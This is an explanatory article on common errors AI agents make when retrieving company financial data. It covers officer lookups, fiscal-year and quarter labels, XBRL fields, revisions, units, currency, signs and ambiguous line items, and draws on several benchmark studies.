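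When Amin described the database more fully to the model, the system began answering these questions instead of declining them, and it made more false statements.

Amin shows how the error happens but did not measure how often a system names the wrong finance chief, so the six false statements are not an error rate for officer lookups. Amin deliberately chose people who shared a surname with others, except for one control, and also wrote the questions and built the graph. The questions started with a person and asked for companies, whereas a typical lookup starts with a company and asks for its finance chief. Surname confusion should be less of a problem in a typical lookup, because a filing usually gives the officer's full name.

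### Why an officer's name needs a date

A more likely mistake with a finance chief or chief executive is to name someone who held the post at another time, so a question about an officer needs a date, just as a question about total assets does. According to QVeris, Sun Communities announced in July 2025 that Charles D. Young would become its chief executive on October 1. Young is the wrong answer to a question about August 2025, even though the company had already announced his appointment.

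US companies name their officers in several documents, which relate to different dates. The principal executive officer and the principal financial officer must sign the 10-K, along with the chief accounting officer or controller and a majority of the directors. The signatures show who held office on the signing date, usually some weeks after the fiscal year ended. In JPMorganChase's 10-K for 2025, the report on internal controls, dated February 13, 2026, names James Dimon as chief executive and Jeremy Barnum as chief financial officer. If a chief financial officer serves the whole fiscal year and leaves in January, the successor signs.

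The proxy statement, which a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, reports the pay of everyone who served as principal executive officer or principal financial officer at any time in the last fiscal year. If the principal financial officer changed during that year, the pay table may list two people who held the post, or three if one served in the interim. An agent that takes the first name it finds may pick someone who has left the post.

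Between annual reports, companies disclose changes of officer mainly on Form 8-K, which they use to report important events. A company generally has four business days to report that its principal financial officer is leaving or that it has appointed a new one, though it can delay the notice of an appointment until it makes the news public. The notice usually gives the date the change takes effect, which is the date an agent needs.

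The "principal financial officer", a legal role, is usually but not always the person with the job title "chief financial officer". For several years Safra Catz signed Oracle's 10-K as both principal executive and principal financial officer, and no one at the company had the title of chief financial officer. An agent asked for Oracle's chief financial officer in those years would have been wrong to answer "Safra Catz". An interim finance chief normally fills the legal role too, and should be identified as interim in the answer. Some posts have joint holders, and an answer that names only one of them is incomplete. Netflix, for example, made Greg Peters co-chief executive alongside Ted Sarandos in January 2023.

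An agent that confuses a parent company with its subsidiary can also name the wrong officer. JPMorganChase's *2025 Annual Report* includes a letter by Marianne Lake about the consumer business. The letter's web address labels it a CEO letter, but the group's chief executive is Dimon. JPMorgan Chase Bank has its own chief financial officer, and Barnum's signature for the group does not establish who that is. The bank's call report does not provide the name either, because regulators keep the signing officer's name confidential.

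To find who held a post at a listed company on a given date, an agent can start with the last 10-K signed before that date. It then needs to read any later 8-K about a change of officers, including one filed after that date if the change took effect before it.

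## Picking the wrong fiscal year or quarter

A request for a company's 2023 revenue can have more than one reasonable answer, because companies end their fiscal years at different times and number them differently. Walmart and Target, two US retailers, both ended a fiscal year in late January 2023. Walmart calls it fiscal 2023, after the calendar year it ended in, while Target calls it fiscal 2022, after the calendar year it began in. Large Japanese companies, many of which end their fiscal year in March, also differ in which calendar year they name it after.

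| Company | Period | Company's own label |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | February 2022 to January 2023 | Fiscal 2023 |
| Target | 52 weeks to January 28, 2023 | Fiscal 2022 |
| Toyota | April 2022 to March 2023 | Fiscal 2023 |
| Sony | April 2022 to March 2023 | FY2022 |

An agent that asks for "2023" sales gets figures mostly from calendar 2022 for Walmart and Toyota, and mostly from calendar 2023 for Target and Sony.

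Taking the fiscal year from the period's end date doesn't always work either. Johnson & Johnson's fiscal years last 52 or 53 weeks and end on the Sunday nearest the end of December. Fiscal 2022 ended on January 1, 2023, and fiscal 2023 ended on December 31, 2023. No fiscal year ended in calendar 2020.

When a company's fiscal year differs from the calendar year, its quarters do too. The gun maker Smith & Wesson ends its fiscal year on April 30, so its fourth quarter of fiscal 2015 ran from February to April 2015. An agent that reads "Q4 2015" as a calendar quarter looks at October to December 2015, which is eight months too late.

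A figure can also have the right end date but cover the wrong length of time, as with Starbucks' quarterly and yearly revenue. Quarterly cash flow is harder to retrieve because a US 10-Q usually gives cash flow only for the year to date. An agent that needs the second quarter alone has to subtract the first-quarter figure from the half-year figure.

Forecasts have two dates, the day the company issued the forecast and the period it covers. A database can file a forecast under either.

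### Period errors in FinRetrieval

Kim and Huang traced the causes of all 46 wrong answers from the most accurate agent in FinRetrieval, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning and Daloopa's database. The agent used the wrong period in 29 of them (63%), the wrong series in nine and the wrong sign in one. The remaining seven came from other mistakes.

The eight configurations with the database averaged about 27 period errors each, so the best agent did no better than the rest on periods. It did better overall because it made only 17 other errors, against an average of 36. Better models and longer reasoning apparently did little to reduce period errors. This fits Kim and Huang's explanation that the agents lacked information, since the tool's description didn't include how the database numbers fiscal years.

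Kim and Huang's main example is a question about revenue for the fiscal year ended March 2023. The agent identified the correct twelve months but asked Daloopa's database for "2023FY". Daloopa labels a fiscal year by the calendar year in which it starts, so April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY". The agent therefore returned the company's actual revenue for the following fiscal year.

On March 11, 2021, the software company Domo reported results for the year ended January 31, 2021 and forecast revenue of $56.5 million to $57.5 million for the first quarter of fiscal 2022 (Domo, 2021). When asked for the low end of that range, the agent requested "2022Q1", the quarter that the forecast covered, and got $60 million instead of $56.5 million.

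The $60 million probably came from Domo's next earnings release, on May 27, 2021, which gave it as the low end of the forecast for the second quarter. Daloopa files a forecast under the period whose results the company is announcing at the time, so its first-quarter entry held the second-quarter forecast. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake, because the supposed first-quarter forecast was close to Domo's actual first-quarter revenue of $60.1 million.

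According to Kim and Huang, the agent should have requested "2020FY". Domo calls that year fiscal 2021, so the agent needed to know both that Daloopa files forecasts by when they were announced and that it labels the year differently from Domo. If the agent had known only the first convention, it would probably have asked for "2021FY" and received a forecast from March 2022. The other label in the example, "2022Q1", matches Domo's own numbering. If the paper gives both labels correctly, Daloopa uses different rules to number quarters and years, and a one-line explanation of its convention would not be enough.

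Kim and Huang also use Smith & Wesson's fourth quarter of fiscal 2015 as an example, but they date it a month too early, as January to March 2015, which is the nearest calendar quarter. According to the company's 10-K, the fiscal year ended on April 30, 2015, so the quarter ran from February to April. The expected answer, a loss of $53 thousand from the discontinued security division, is still right, because Smith & Wesson (2015) reported the same figure for the three months to April 30 in its earnings release.

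Daloopa often stores year-end totals under the fourth quarter instead of the full year. Marriott Vacations' timeshare sales for the whole of 2020, for example, were stored under "2020Q4", so an agent that asked for "2020FY" missed them. An agent that does find such a total could mistake it for a three-month figure because of its label.

Of the 26 first searches that failed because of the period label, about 12 involved the numbering of years or quarters, seven requested annual data that the database stored by quarter, and six involved a forecast. The agent sometimes recovered after a failed search, so these counts don't measure how often its final answers were wrong.

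The paper's count of period errors also slightly understates how often figures covered the wrong stretch of time, because it leaves out cases where a quarter was confused with the year to date. The paper classes those as "wrong field" errors.

Agents that read documents also pick the wrong period. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on SEC filings, has a separate error type for answers that use the wrong fiscal year or quarter, as does Chi and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers. Documenting one vendor's labels would not help with these errors.

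### Why agents did better on US companies

With access to the database and reasoning enabled, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 93.4% of questions about US companies and 87.8% of questions about other companies. The US group includes foreign companies whose shares trade on US exchanges. Kim and Huang attribute the gap to fiscal years, and most of it disappears when the questions are grouped by fiscal year-end. The number of questions in each row below, and the accuracy in the second row, are calculated from percentages in the paper.

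| Year-end | US questions | US accuracy | Non-US questions | Non-US accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 206 | 95.6% | 119 | 95.8% |
| Other or unknown | 65 | 86.2% | 110 | 79.1% |
| All | 271 | 93.4% | 229 | 87.8% |

When a company's fiscal year ends in December, it matches the calendar year. It then has the same label whether it is named for the year it starts or the year it ends, and its quarters match calendar quarters. The agent was about equally accurate on US and non-US companies with December year-ends. But 48% of the non-US questions were about companies whose year-end was in another month or unknown, compared with 24% of the US questions.

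That difference in mix accounts for about 4 of the 5.6 points. The remaining 1.6 come from lower accuracy on non-US companies in the second row. Kim and Huang are therefore mostly right that the gap comes from data conventions and not from the models, though there may also be a smaller second cause.

Accuracy was lowest for companies with March year-ends, at 64.7%. The agent answered only 11 of 17 questions correctly in this group, and with so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. For companies with September year-ends, accuracy was 78.6% on 42 questions.

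The paper is almost certainly wrong to describe September year-ends as common among Indian companies, a claim Daloopa repeats in its summary. India's Companies Act of 2013 sets March 31 as the end of a company's financial year, with exceptions mainly for companies tied to a foreign group. The error may be only in the text, but if Kim and Huang sorted Indian companies into the September group, the accuracy figures for both March and September are unreliable. That mistake would not affect the comparison between December and all other year-ends.

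### The fiscal-year field in SEC data

An agent can avoid a vendor's labels by taking figures from the SEC's free company-facts service, which returns the values a company has reported under standard XBRL tags. Each value comes with the fields "fy" (fiscal year) and "fp" (fiscal period). These describe the filing that contained the value, although they seem to describe the value itself.

The programmer jayjyli came across the problem in these two records of Alphabet's total assets, which the post *what does the end property mean in the xbrl data* mislabels as current assets.

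| Date of the balance | Total assets | fy | fp | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2018 | $206,935 million | 2018 | Q1 | April 24, 2018 |
| December 31, 2017 | $197,295 million | 2018 | Q3 | October 26, 2018 |

The second balance is from the end of 2017. Alphabet repeated it for comparison next to the new balance in its 10-Q for the third quarter of 2018. An agent that asks for the third quarter of fiscal 2018 will therefore receive the balances for both December 2017 and September 2018.

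The SEC does not define "fy" and "fp" on its page about the service, but its other documentation confirms what they mean. The SEC's *Financial Statement Data Sets*, a guide to a bulk download of the same kind of data, lists both among the fields that describe a whole submission, while each number has its own end date and length in quarters. The SEC's *EDGAR XBRL Guide*, a technical manual for companies that file, defines the underlying tags as the filer's fiscal year and the fiscal period of the report.

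Starbucks' 10-K for fiscal 2020 contains total assets for both 2020 and 2019. The two figures differ by about $10.2 billion, but under these definitions both have the fiscal year 2020. A 10-K also usually shows three years of revenue, so an agent that filters on "fy" and takes the first result may return a figure from one or two years earlier.

The dates attached to the value are a safer guide to its period. The end date is enough for a balance, but revenue also needs a start date, because a third-quarter 10-Q reports both three and nine months of revenue, and the two figures have the same end date, "fy" and "fp". Instead of a start date, the bulk download gives the number of quarters covered, which is 1 or 3 for these revenue figures and 0 for a balance. It also rounds end dates to the nearest month-end, so Starbucks' September 27, 2020 becomes September 30, and an agent that searches for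 the exact date will not find it there.

Companies fill in the fiscal-year field themselves and sometimes get it wrong. *Understanding Key Financial Statement Dates* (2013) shows a filing with 2012 in the field although all its dates pointed to fiscal 2011. Checks have been added since then. XBRL US, an industry body that promotes the XBRL format, has a rule that catches mismatches between the dates and the stated quarter, such as a report that covers 270 days but is labelled as the second quarter. The SEC's checks on the fiscal-year and quarter fields mainly test whether the company has filled them in, and a failed check produces a warning but does not stop the filing.

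In the XBRL US forum thread *searching fiscal periods*, Jim Truscott describes a search for full-year data that also returned records labelled as second-quarter. Truscott's team ignores the labels filers enter and works out comparable fiscal years itself.

The SEC offers another service, called frames, for comparing many companies over the same calendar period. For each company, it picks the value whose dates best fit that period, and an annual value may cover anywhere from 335 to 395 days. By that rule, Domo's year to January 2021 should appear under calendar 2020, although Domo calls it fiscal 2021. An agent that treats these calendar years as fiscal years will make the same mistake that agents made with Daloopa's labels.

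### When a company revises a figure

An agent can pick the right period and still find two values for the same figure, because companies revise figures they have already published. They sometimes do this to correct an error, but more often because they have sold a business or adopted a new accounting rule. The later report then shows the earlier year on the new basis.

Smith & Wesson sold its security division in July 2012. Before it decided to sell, it had reported the division as part of its continuing business. Its 10-K for fiscal 2015 puts the division's results on a separate line for every year shown, and most other figures in the report leave the division out. After a sale like this, the same past year can have two correct revenue figures, one with the division and one without. An analyst measuring the remaining business's growth needs the revised figure, while one studying how investors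 reacted at the time needs the original.

When a company corrects an error in a figure it reported, the corrected figure replaces the original as a description of the business, but the original is still the right answer to a question about what the company first reported.

Figures can differ slightly even without a formal revision. The $53 thousand loss in Smith & Wesson's release appears as $54 thousand in the 10-K published soon afterwards, probably because of rounding. The first three quarters' losses were $62 thousand, $41 thousand and $57 thousand, so the fourth must be $54 thousand to match the full-year loss of $214 thousand. FinRetrieval's answer key lists only $53 thousand, so a strict grader could reject an answer taken from the audited annual report.

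SEC data only partly helps to tell versions of a figure apart. The bulk download has a field that marks filings the company later amended, so it misses figures that changed only because the next year's 10-K presented them differently. A marked filing may also have no revised numbers, because companies also use amendments to change text. The frames service returns the most recently filed value for the period, so an agent that uses it gets the revised figure without any notice that an earlier one exists.

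To find the originally reported figure, an agent can list all values with the same tag, dates and unit and take the one filed first. If the values differ, the agent should name the filing it used. Kim and Huang have no separate category for revised figures, so their study does not show how often agents choose the wrong version.

### Would better documentation fix the errors?

Kim and Huang propose explaining the database's conventions in the tool description, the text a model reads before it decides how to call a tool. They argue that this could remove most of the remaining errors without a better model. In its summary of the study, Daloopa estimates that better documentation of periods "addresses 63% of errors".

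That figure is the share of errors that involved periods, so it is an upper limit on the share that documentation could prevent, not a measured effect. If documentation prevented all 29 period errors and caused no new ones, the best agent's accuracy would rise from 90.8% to 96.6%. Preventing the nine wrong-series errors as well would raise it to 98.4%, below the 99% that Daloopa presents as the goal.

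In the March 2023 example, the agent had identified the right twelve months and lacked only the right label. A sentence such as "2022FY means the fiscal year that began in 2022" would probably have been enough. Adding such a sentence would take little work and is likely to bring some improvement.

Other cases need more than a sentence. An agent must know when a company's fiscal year ends to convert its fiscal quarters into calendar quarters, so Kim and Huang suggest that the database supply year-end dates or accept both kinds of label. Forecasts and annual values stored under the fourth quarter each need their own instruction. Because the labels in the Domo example are inconsistent, Daloopa may also have to correct its numbering before it can describe the system accurately.

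Neither the paper nor Daloopa's summary reports a test of the proposal. Daloopa could easily run one, since the 500 questions and the original tool calls are public and it controls the tool description. It could add the explanation to the description, repeat the questions and count the period errors again.

Ma and colleagues came closest to a test, with a system that writes itself new instructions after it makes mistakes. In one case, the system was asked about a company's disclosures for fiscal 2025 but based its answer on later changes to export controls, which the retrieved documents also covered. It then wrote a rule, "Period Align", to prefer evidence from the filing period that matches the question and to send the answer for review if later events would change it. The rule passed the system's checks, and the system afterwards answered correctly.

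This suggests that a written instruction can correct a period error. But it is a single case about conflicting passages of text, and the system already had the dates it needed, whereas the agents in FinRetrieval had to guess what a label meant.

The database could return the start and end dates with every value, which would be more reliable. The agent could then compare "April 1, 2023 to March 31, 2024" with the question and detect a wrong year, whatever the label. XBRL facts already include these dates, and the SEC's filing data gives the month and day each company's fiscal year ends. An agent can work out the dates before it searches, then check them against the dates returned with the value before it answers. The answer can then give the period in full, as "the year ended March 31, 2023", so the reader does not have to guess what "2023" means.

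## Misreading units, currency and sign

The scale given above a table often comes with an exception, such as "in millions, except per share data". Starbucks reported earnings of $0.79 a share for fiscal 2020 in a statement where most other amounts were in millions. An agent that applied the scale to every row would report $790,000 a share. Employee numbers, shop counts and ratios are open to the same error, and a note at the back of a filing may use a different scale from the balance sheet.

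The ten small models in Nandula's test correctly answered an average of 79.2% of questions about current-period figures in the main statements, but only 50.5% of those about units and per-share amounts. Scale and unit errors made up 57% of the wrong answers that passed a quotation check. That share was still 54% when Nandula left out 30 questions whose page did not state a scale, so the models mostly made these errors on pages that did state it.

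### How inline XBRL stores a number

In inline XBRL, the kind embedded in a filing's web page, each number's tag has a "scale" attribute that gives the power of ten by which to multiply the displayed number. A displayed 1,234 means 1,234,000,000 with a scale of 6, but 1,234,000 with a scale of 3. For percentages the scale is usually −2, so a displayed 2.5 becomes 0.025.

Another attribute, "decimals", looks similar but only describes rounding. A figure that the company rounded to the nearest million has a "decimals" value of −6, whatever scale the page uses. Software that handles XBRL properly applies the scale but not "decimals", so databases built from the tags hold the full amount. An agent that opens the filing as a web page may not receive either attribute, because many page readers remove hidden tags before passing the text to the model.

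### The same accounts as text, HTML and XBRL

In *Can AI be trusted with financial data?*, Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos measured how much the format of the accounts matters. They asked a language model for 26 items, such as total assets and current income tax expense, from a random sample of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. The model received the accounts as plain text, HTML (the format of web pages) or XBRL. The error rates below come from a summary by Markelevich (2025) and Lugo's news report, *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*.

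| Error rate | Text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Scale errors only | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| Items from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Items from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |

Subtracting the scale errors leaves error rates of 10.08% for text, 9.94% for HTML and 9.08% for XBRL. XBRL therefore removed nearly all the scale errors but only a few of the others. It helped most with the notes, where the model had been wrong more than a quarter of the time and became slightly more accurate than it was on the main statements.

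Even with XBRL, about 9% of the answers were wrong. Lugo describes a model that picked the wrong figure or confused one line item with another. It invented figures in fewer than 2% of cases when it had the filing to work from. A contributor to XBRL International's website asked a model the same question five times about companies whose revenue rose while their net income fell in 2024. The model gave five different answers, all based on real disclosures. The contributor traced this to the SEC's list of standard tags, which had 80 concepts related to revenue.

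Some of the remaining 9% may not be misreadings. The researchers used commercial databases, apparently as the source of the right answers, and vendors sometimes regroup line items to make companies easier to compare. A model could then copy a figure exactly from the filing and still give a different figure from the vendor's.

Markelevich describes the model only as "an untrained LLM", which probably means it had no extra training for this task. According to Lugo, the team later repeated the test with a newer version of Google's Gemini, so the first model was probably an older Gemini. The newer one made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. Markelevich's summary dates from July 2025, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since. They probably make fewer scale errors on plain text, which would reduce the advantage of XBRL found in this study. The researchers also found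 more errors for large companies and companies with many business segments, which are often the ones investors ask about most.

### Scale errors in companies' own tags

With XBRL, the company applies the scale instead of the reader, and companies can get it wrong too. Suppose a table is in millions but the person preparing the filing enters a scale of 3 instead of 6. The page still shows 1,234 under the right heading, so a reader sees nothing wrong. But an agent that uses the XBRL data gets $1,234,000, which is a thousand times too small.

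In a sample letter to companies in September 2023, SEC staff described a similar problem with a company that tagged its shares outstanding as a whole number on the cover page and in thousands on the balance sheet, so the two values did not match. XBRL US publishes automatic checks that companies can run before filing, including one for negative values in items that cannot be negative.

It is unclear how common such errors are. *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (2024) refers to "a high error rate" in XBRL filing but gives no number. Two findings suggest that wrong scales, in particular, are rare. If Markelevich's right answers came from commercial databases, the 0.11% includes cases where the company itself tagged the wrong scale, so such mistakes affected at most about one in 900 figures, unless the vendors copied the errors. Nandula's answer key came from companies'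 tags, and an AI assistant checked 400 of those values against the filings and judged all of them correct. This suggests an error rate below about 1% for large US companies, though smaller companies may do worse.

Even a low error rate matters to someone who downloads data in bulk, because a large company's 10-K can contain more than a thousand tagged facts. One way to find the errors is to compare a total with the sum of its parts. *FinAuditing* (2025) tests models on this task by asking them to extract the value the company tagged, calculate what it should be from the related line items, and report both. A total that is a thousand times smaller than the sum of its parts almost certainly has the wrong scale.

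### When the heading is in another chunk

Indian accounts often use two easily confused scales, the lakh (100,000) and the crore (100 lakh, or 10 million). *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) examines the 780-page audited accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat for 2024–25, which use both. In the converted text, 666 lines give the unit as lakh and 50 give it as crore. The line stating a figure's unit is a median of 13 lines above the figure, and can be up to 143 lines above.

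A system that splits a report into chunks can separate a figure from the heading that gives its unit. Tamang and colleagues counted how many chunks with numeric table rows lacked a unit or a fiscal year, comparing fixed-size chunks with those from an improved method. At each cut, the improved method looks back up to 200 lines for the nearest headings with a unit and a year and copies them to the top of the next chunk.

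| Chunk size | No unit, fixed size | No unit, improved | No year, fixed size | No year, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 characters | 67.4% | 14.7% | 73.8% | 30.1% |
| 2,000 characters | 18.0% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 characters | 5.4% | 0.4% | 40.5% | 27.2% |

The improved method almost solves the unit problem with chunks of 2,000 characters. But about 28% of chunks still have no year, and changing the chunk size hardly affects this share. Tamang and colleagues explain that the report gives the year once for a table that can run over many pages. They argue that no system can recover the year if it splits the document before receiving the question. That seems too strong, since a method that looked back further than 200 lines, or recorded each table's year in advance, might recover some of the missing years.

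### Keyword search did about as well as an agent

Tamang and colleagues then asked 51 questions about the report, 24 of which were lookups of a single printed figure. They compared several ways of finding the evidence, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their own system, READ, leaves the document whole. An agent searches it for words or numbers and chooses how many lines to read around each match, so it can move up the page to find the heading. The other systems retrieve chunks of the document by keyword, similarity of meaning or both.

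| System | All 51 questions | 24 single-figure lookups |
|---|---|---|
| READ (agent reads the whole document) | 58.8% | 70.8% |
| Keyword search | 51.0% | 62.5% |
| Keywords and meaning combined | 29.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent that searches by meaning | 27.5% | 16.7% |
| Search by meaning | 15.7% | 12.5% |

READ's lead over keyword search could easily be chance. The two methods differed in correctness on 22 questions, with READ right on 13 and keyword search right on 9. Keyword search also cost about a third as much and took about a third of the time. Searching by meaning did much worse, although its accuracy on all the questions rose to 35.3% when it retrieved 16 chunks instead of 8. The report has thousands of table rows that are similar in meaning, but a row's name is often distinctive enough for a keyword search to find.

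These scores are weak evidence about unit errors, though, because the systems that retrieved chunks used the improved method at 2,000 characters, which kept the unit in almost every chunk. Their failures came mainly from rows that never reached the model, refusals to answer, and figures that did not appear in the retrieved text. Tamang and colleagues show how often a heading goes missing, but not how often an agent then mistakes lakh for crore.

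The results also come from one document and a model that is now old. All three researchers work for or are affiliated with TwoSpoon, which paid for the work, and they designed both READ and the questions. After an early version of the test showed no significant differences, they added two batches of questions, knowing that these covered areas where chunk retrieval is weak. The accuracy of search by meaning fell from 24.0% to 15.7% as the test grew. Their finding about keyword search is more convincing because it counts against their own system.

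### Lost decimal points

Many annual reports outside the US exist only as PDFs, which store where each character sits on the page but often not which table cell it belongs to. Software has to rebuild the tables before a model can read them as text. The Gujarat report lists loans with interest rates of 11.00% and 10.00%. The converter put the digits in one cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so the text had "1100" and "1000". An agent that copied the right row exactly would report an interest rate of 1,100%.

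Such damage affected only 3.0% of the report's numeric rows, and just 11 rows (0.09%) had a number of the wrong size. But nearly all the detached decimal points were in two of the report's statements, so questions about those two were much more likely to get a wrong answer. Better searching cannot fix this, because the text itself is wrong. Tamang and colleagues chose this converter because the alternatives did worse. One separated the row names from their figures, and another put up to 30 rows into a single cell.

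Newer systems can read a page as an image, and some do it well. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 configurations on 4,317 pages, including pages of financial statements. On tables, the best document converter scored 94.6 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1. The scoring is meant to take at least ten points off a page for one serious error, such as a changed number, however long the page is, so the scores are not percentages of correct cells. Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which makes the top-scoring converter.

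Their work on the scoring also shows how a test can miss a decimal-point error. An early version treated a change from 35 to 3.5 in some tables as a change of wording and took off too few points. Its penalty was large enough in only 56% of the 45 tables they tried. Correcting the rule raised this to 98%. Older similarity measures have a more general weakness, because one wrong digit barely changes the score of a long page.

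Commas and full stops can mislead an agent even when the conversion is perfect. In German accounts, 1.234 normally means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four. Indian accounts group digits differently, so 4,72,397.46 is the same number as 472,397.46. The Gujarat report has 14,269 numbers with commas, and an exact search for "48964.89" misses the printed "48,964.89", so READ's search ignores commas.

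### Which currency the figure is in

A company may report in one currency while its shares trade in another. Canadian National Railway reports in Canadian dollars, but its New York shares trade in US dollars, and both currencies use the "$" sign. Shell reports in US dollars, while its London shares trade in pence.

An agent that combines a share price with a figure from the accounts gets a meaningless result if the two are in different units or currencies. Suppose a company's London shares cost 2,700 pence and it earned $3 a share. Dividing 2,700 by 3 gives a price-earnings ratio of 900. The price is £27, or about $36 at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, so the correct ratio is about 12. Confusing Canadian with US dollars is harder to notice than this error because it changes the result by much less.

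Some companies print two currencies in the same table. Alibaba reports in Chinese yuan but adds a final column that converts the latest year's figures into US dollars. An agent that mistakes this column for yuan gets a number about one-seventh of the correct size. If it then compares that number with the previous year's yuan figure, the business appears to have shrunk sharply.

Monetary facts in XBRL include a currency code, so an agent can tell which dollar a company means. The agent still has to know which currency the user wants, and a conversion needs an exchange rate for the right date. Companies generally translate a foreign subsidiary's balance sheet at the rate on the closing date and its revenue at an average rate for the year. An agent that uses today's rate for both will get different figures. Agents should therefore give the original amount and the exchange rate alongside any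 converted figure.

Kim and Huang don't count misread currencies separately, so FinRetrieval does not show how common they are.

### Brackets, minus signs and dashes

Companies have several ways to show a negative number. US filings usually put it in brackets, Japanese accounts often use a small triangle, and the Gujarat report has numbers marked "(-)". A row's name can also indicate the sign. A row called "net loss" may show 53 without brackets, because the word "loss" already shows that it is negative.

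In Inline XBRL, the brackets around a negative number sit outside the tag, and a separate attribute marks the number as negative. Software that reads only the digits inside the tag will record a loss as a profit. The sign also depends on how the standard tag defines the item. A cash flow statement shows spending on buildings and equipment in brackets because the money is leaving the company. The usual tag for that row is defined as payments, so the same amount is positive in the data. An agent can therefore find 500 in a database and (500) in the filing, and both are correct.

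Reading the wrong column can also give an answer the wrong sign, as happened with one of Nandula's questions. The task was to find Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 30, 2025, from a row of four figures: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model in the basic setup, answered −2,874 instead of 3,145. It had correctly read the brackets as a minus sign but taken the figure from the neighbouring column.

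Sign errors made up 7% of agents' errors with the database in FinRetrieval, but they are hard to count because both "53" and "−53" are reasonable answers to a question that asks for a company's loss. Nandula did not grade the sign, because companies display negatives inconsistently. Tamang and colleagues' scoring software converted brackets and "(-)" to ordinary negatives before comparing answers. An agent can avoid the ambiguity by using words, such as "a loss of $53 thousand" or "a cash outflow of $500 million".

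A dash in a US filing usually means zero or an amount too small to show at the table's scale. The Gujarat report uses two dots for nil in 17,734 cells. Tamang and colleagues first counted these cells as conversion damage, which overstated the total damage about fortyfold. An agent that treats such a cell as missing data may decline to answer when the right answer is zero.

### Percentages, basis points and powers of ten

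A basis point is one-hundredth of a percentage point. If a bank's interest margin goes from 2.50% to 2.75%, it has risen by 25 basis points, 0.25 percentage points or 10%. An agent that reads "up 25 basis points" and reports a 25% rise implies a new margin of about 3.13%. Many databases store 2.50% as 0.025, while others store it as 2.5. If the format isn't labelled, an agent can be wrong by a factor of 100.

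Models seem to cope well with percentages when the problem is clearly worded. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested four open models, one at two levels of compression, on thousands of short arithmetic problems. Each problem had several versions with the same answer, for example one with 25% and another with 0.25. Switching between percentages and decimals changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

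Mistral Small 4 had much more trouble converting units. It solved 98.0% of 1,000 problems in their original form, but only 69.9% when the quantities were in a smaller unit and the answer had to be in the larger one. In 265 of the 301 wrong answers, the result was off by an exact power of ten. One problem asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, but then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3.

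The same slip in a financial lookup would turn $3,630 thousand into $3,630 million. But Atta-Duncan tested invented word problems, not filings. The other models scored between 97.1% and 99.9% on the converted problems, so this is not a general weakness. Mistral's errors were concentrated in two of the four problem types, and it ran with its reasoning mode off.

A format check would not catch "3630 meters", because it has a number and a valid unit. Ordinary software can convert the amount correctly if the agent gives it the amount and both units. The agent still has to identify the starting unit correctly, which for a printed table means reading the line above the columns.

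## Picking the wrong line or definition: net interest margin and total assets

An agent can have the right company, period and unit and still copy the wrong row, because accounts contain many rows with similar names. Some names also have more than one meaning. In FinRetrieval, Kim and Huang attributed 17% of agents' errors to choosing the wrong data series, the most common named cause after choosing the wrong period.

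### Rows with similar names

A bank's revenue is a good example. Southside Bancshares (2026), a Texas bank holding company, reported interest income of $102.3 million, interest expense of $44.6 million and other income of $12.6 million for the first quarter of 2026. Its summary income statement has no row called "revenue". Interest income plus other income is $114.9 million, but analysts usually subtract interest expense, which leaves $70.3 million. Some banks call this second amount "net revenue" and others "total revenue".

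Totals and their components are also easy to confuse. In Daloopa's database, series with "breakdown" in their names make up 46% of all series and as much as 84% of some categories, so an agent searching for a total may have to find it among many components. Even a series with "total" in its name may be a component. One called "Total cash costs" is listed under the heading "By mine", so it probably gives the total for a single mine.

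Many companies also publish adjusted figures alongside those that accounting rules require. Adjusted profit usually leaves out costs or gains that management considers unusual, and each company decides which ones.

Agents in FinRetrieval had little more than a series' name to guide their choice. The most accurate agent correctly answered 92.9% of balance-sheet questions, 87.5% of segment questions and 86.9% of operating-statistics questions. This order is consistent with standard names helping agents, but each score has a margin of error of 5 to 8 points.

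In *Beyond the Hype*, Turner (2025) reports similar mistakes by Perplexity's financial search tool. When asked for Microsoft's gains and losses on investments, the tool gave only the larger total that included them, although Microsoft disclosed the amount separately. When asked for Amazon's spending on research and development, it gave an outside estimate or a broader row such as "Technology and Infrastructure". According to Turner, Amazon does not disclose that spending, so the right answer was that no such figure exists. Turner tried only a few questions and is chief executive of XBRL International, which has an interest in showing that AI needs XBRL.

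Turner also cites FinTagging, a 2025 test in which models matched figures from filings to a list of more than 10,000 standard US accounting concepts. The best models chose the right concept 17% of the time. Those models are now old, and few lookups require a choice among 10,000 concepts. Turner argues that the task becomes trivial when a model receives the XBRL tags. However, the agent still has to work out which tag the question refers to.

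### One revenue question, five answers

*When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Fastabend, 2026) reports that problem with fully tagged data. In the experiment, mentioned earlier, a model gave five different answers to one question about companies whose revenue rose while their net income fell. Fastabend heads the unit that processes XBRL reports at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, and sits on XBRL International's board.

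Fastabend loaded three years of SEC data on 100 large companies into a database and had a language model query it. After discussing the model's five answers with Claude, Fastabend concluded that the model had been guessing which of 80 revenue concepts to use.

Fastabend thought it would be impractical to tell users to name the exact concept, because few people know the list, and instead wrote a layer of code that chooses the concept that best fits the question. Repeated questions then produced the same answer.

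The answer can still be wrong, because code that always picks the same wrong concept is just as consistent. Fastabend, who has no background in finance, does not vouch for the results. A single concept may also not be enough for this question. Companies use different standard tags for their main revenue row, so a search for one tag can miss companies that use another.

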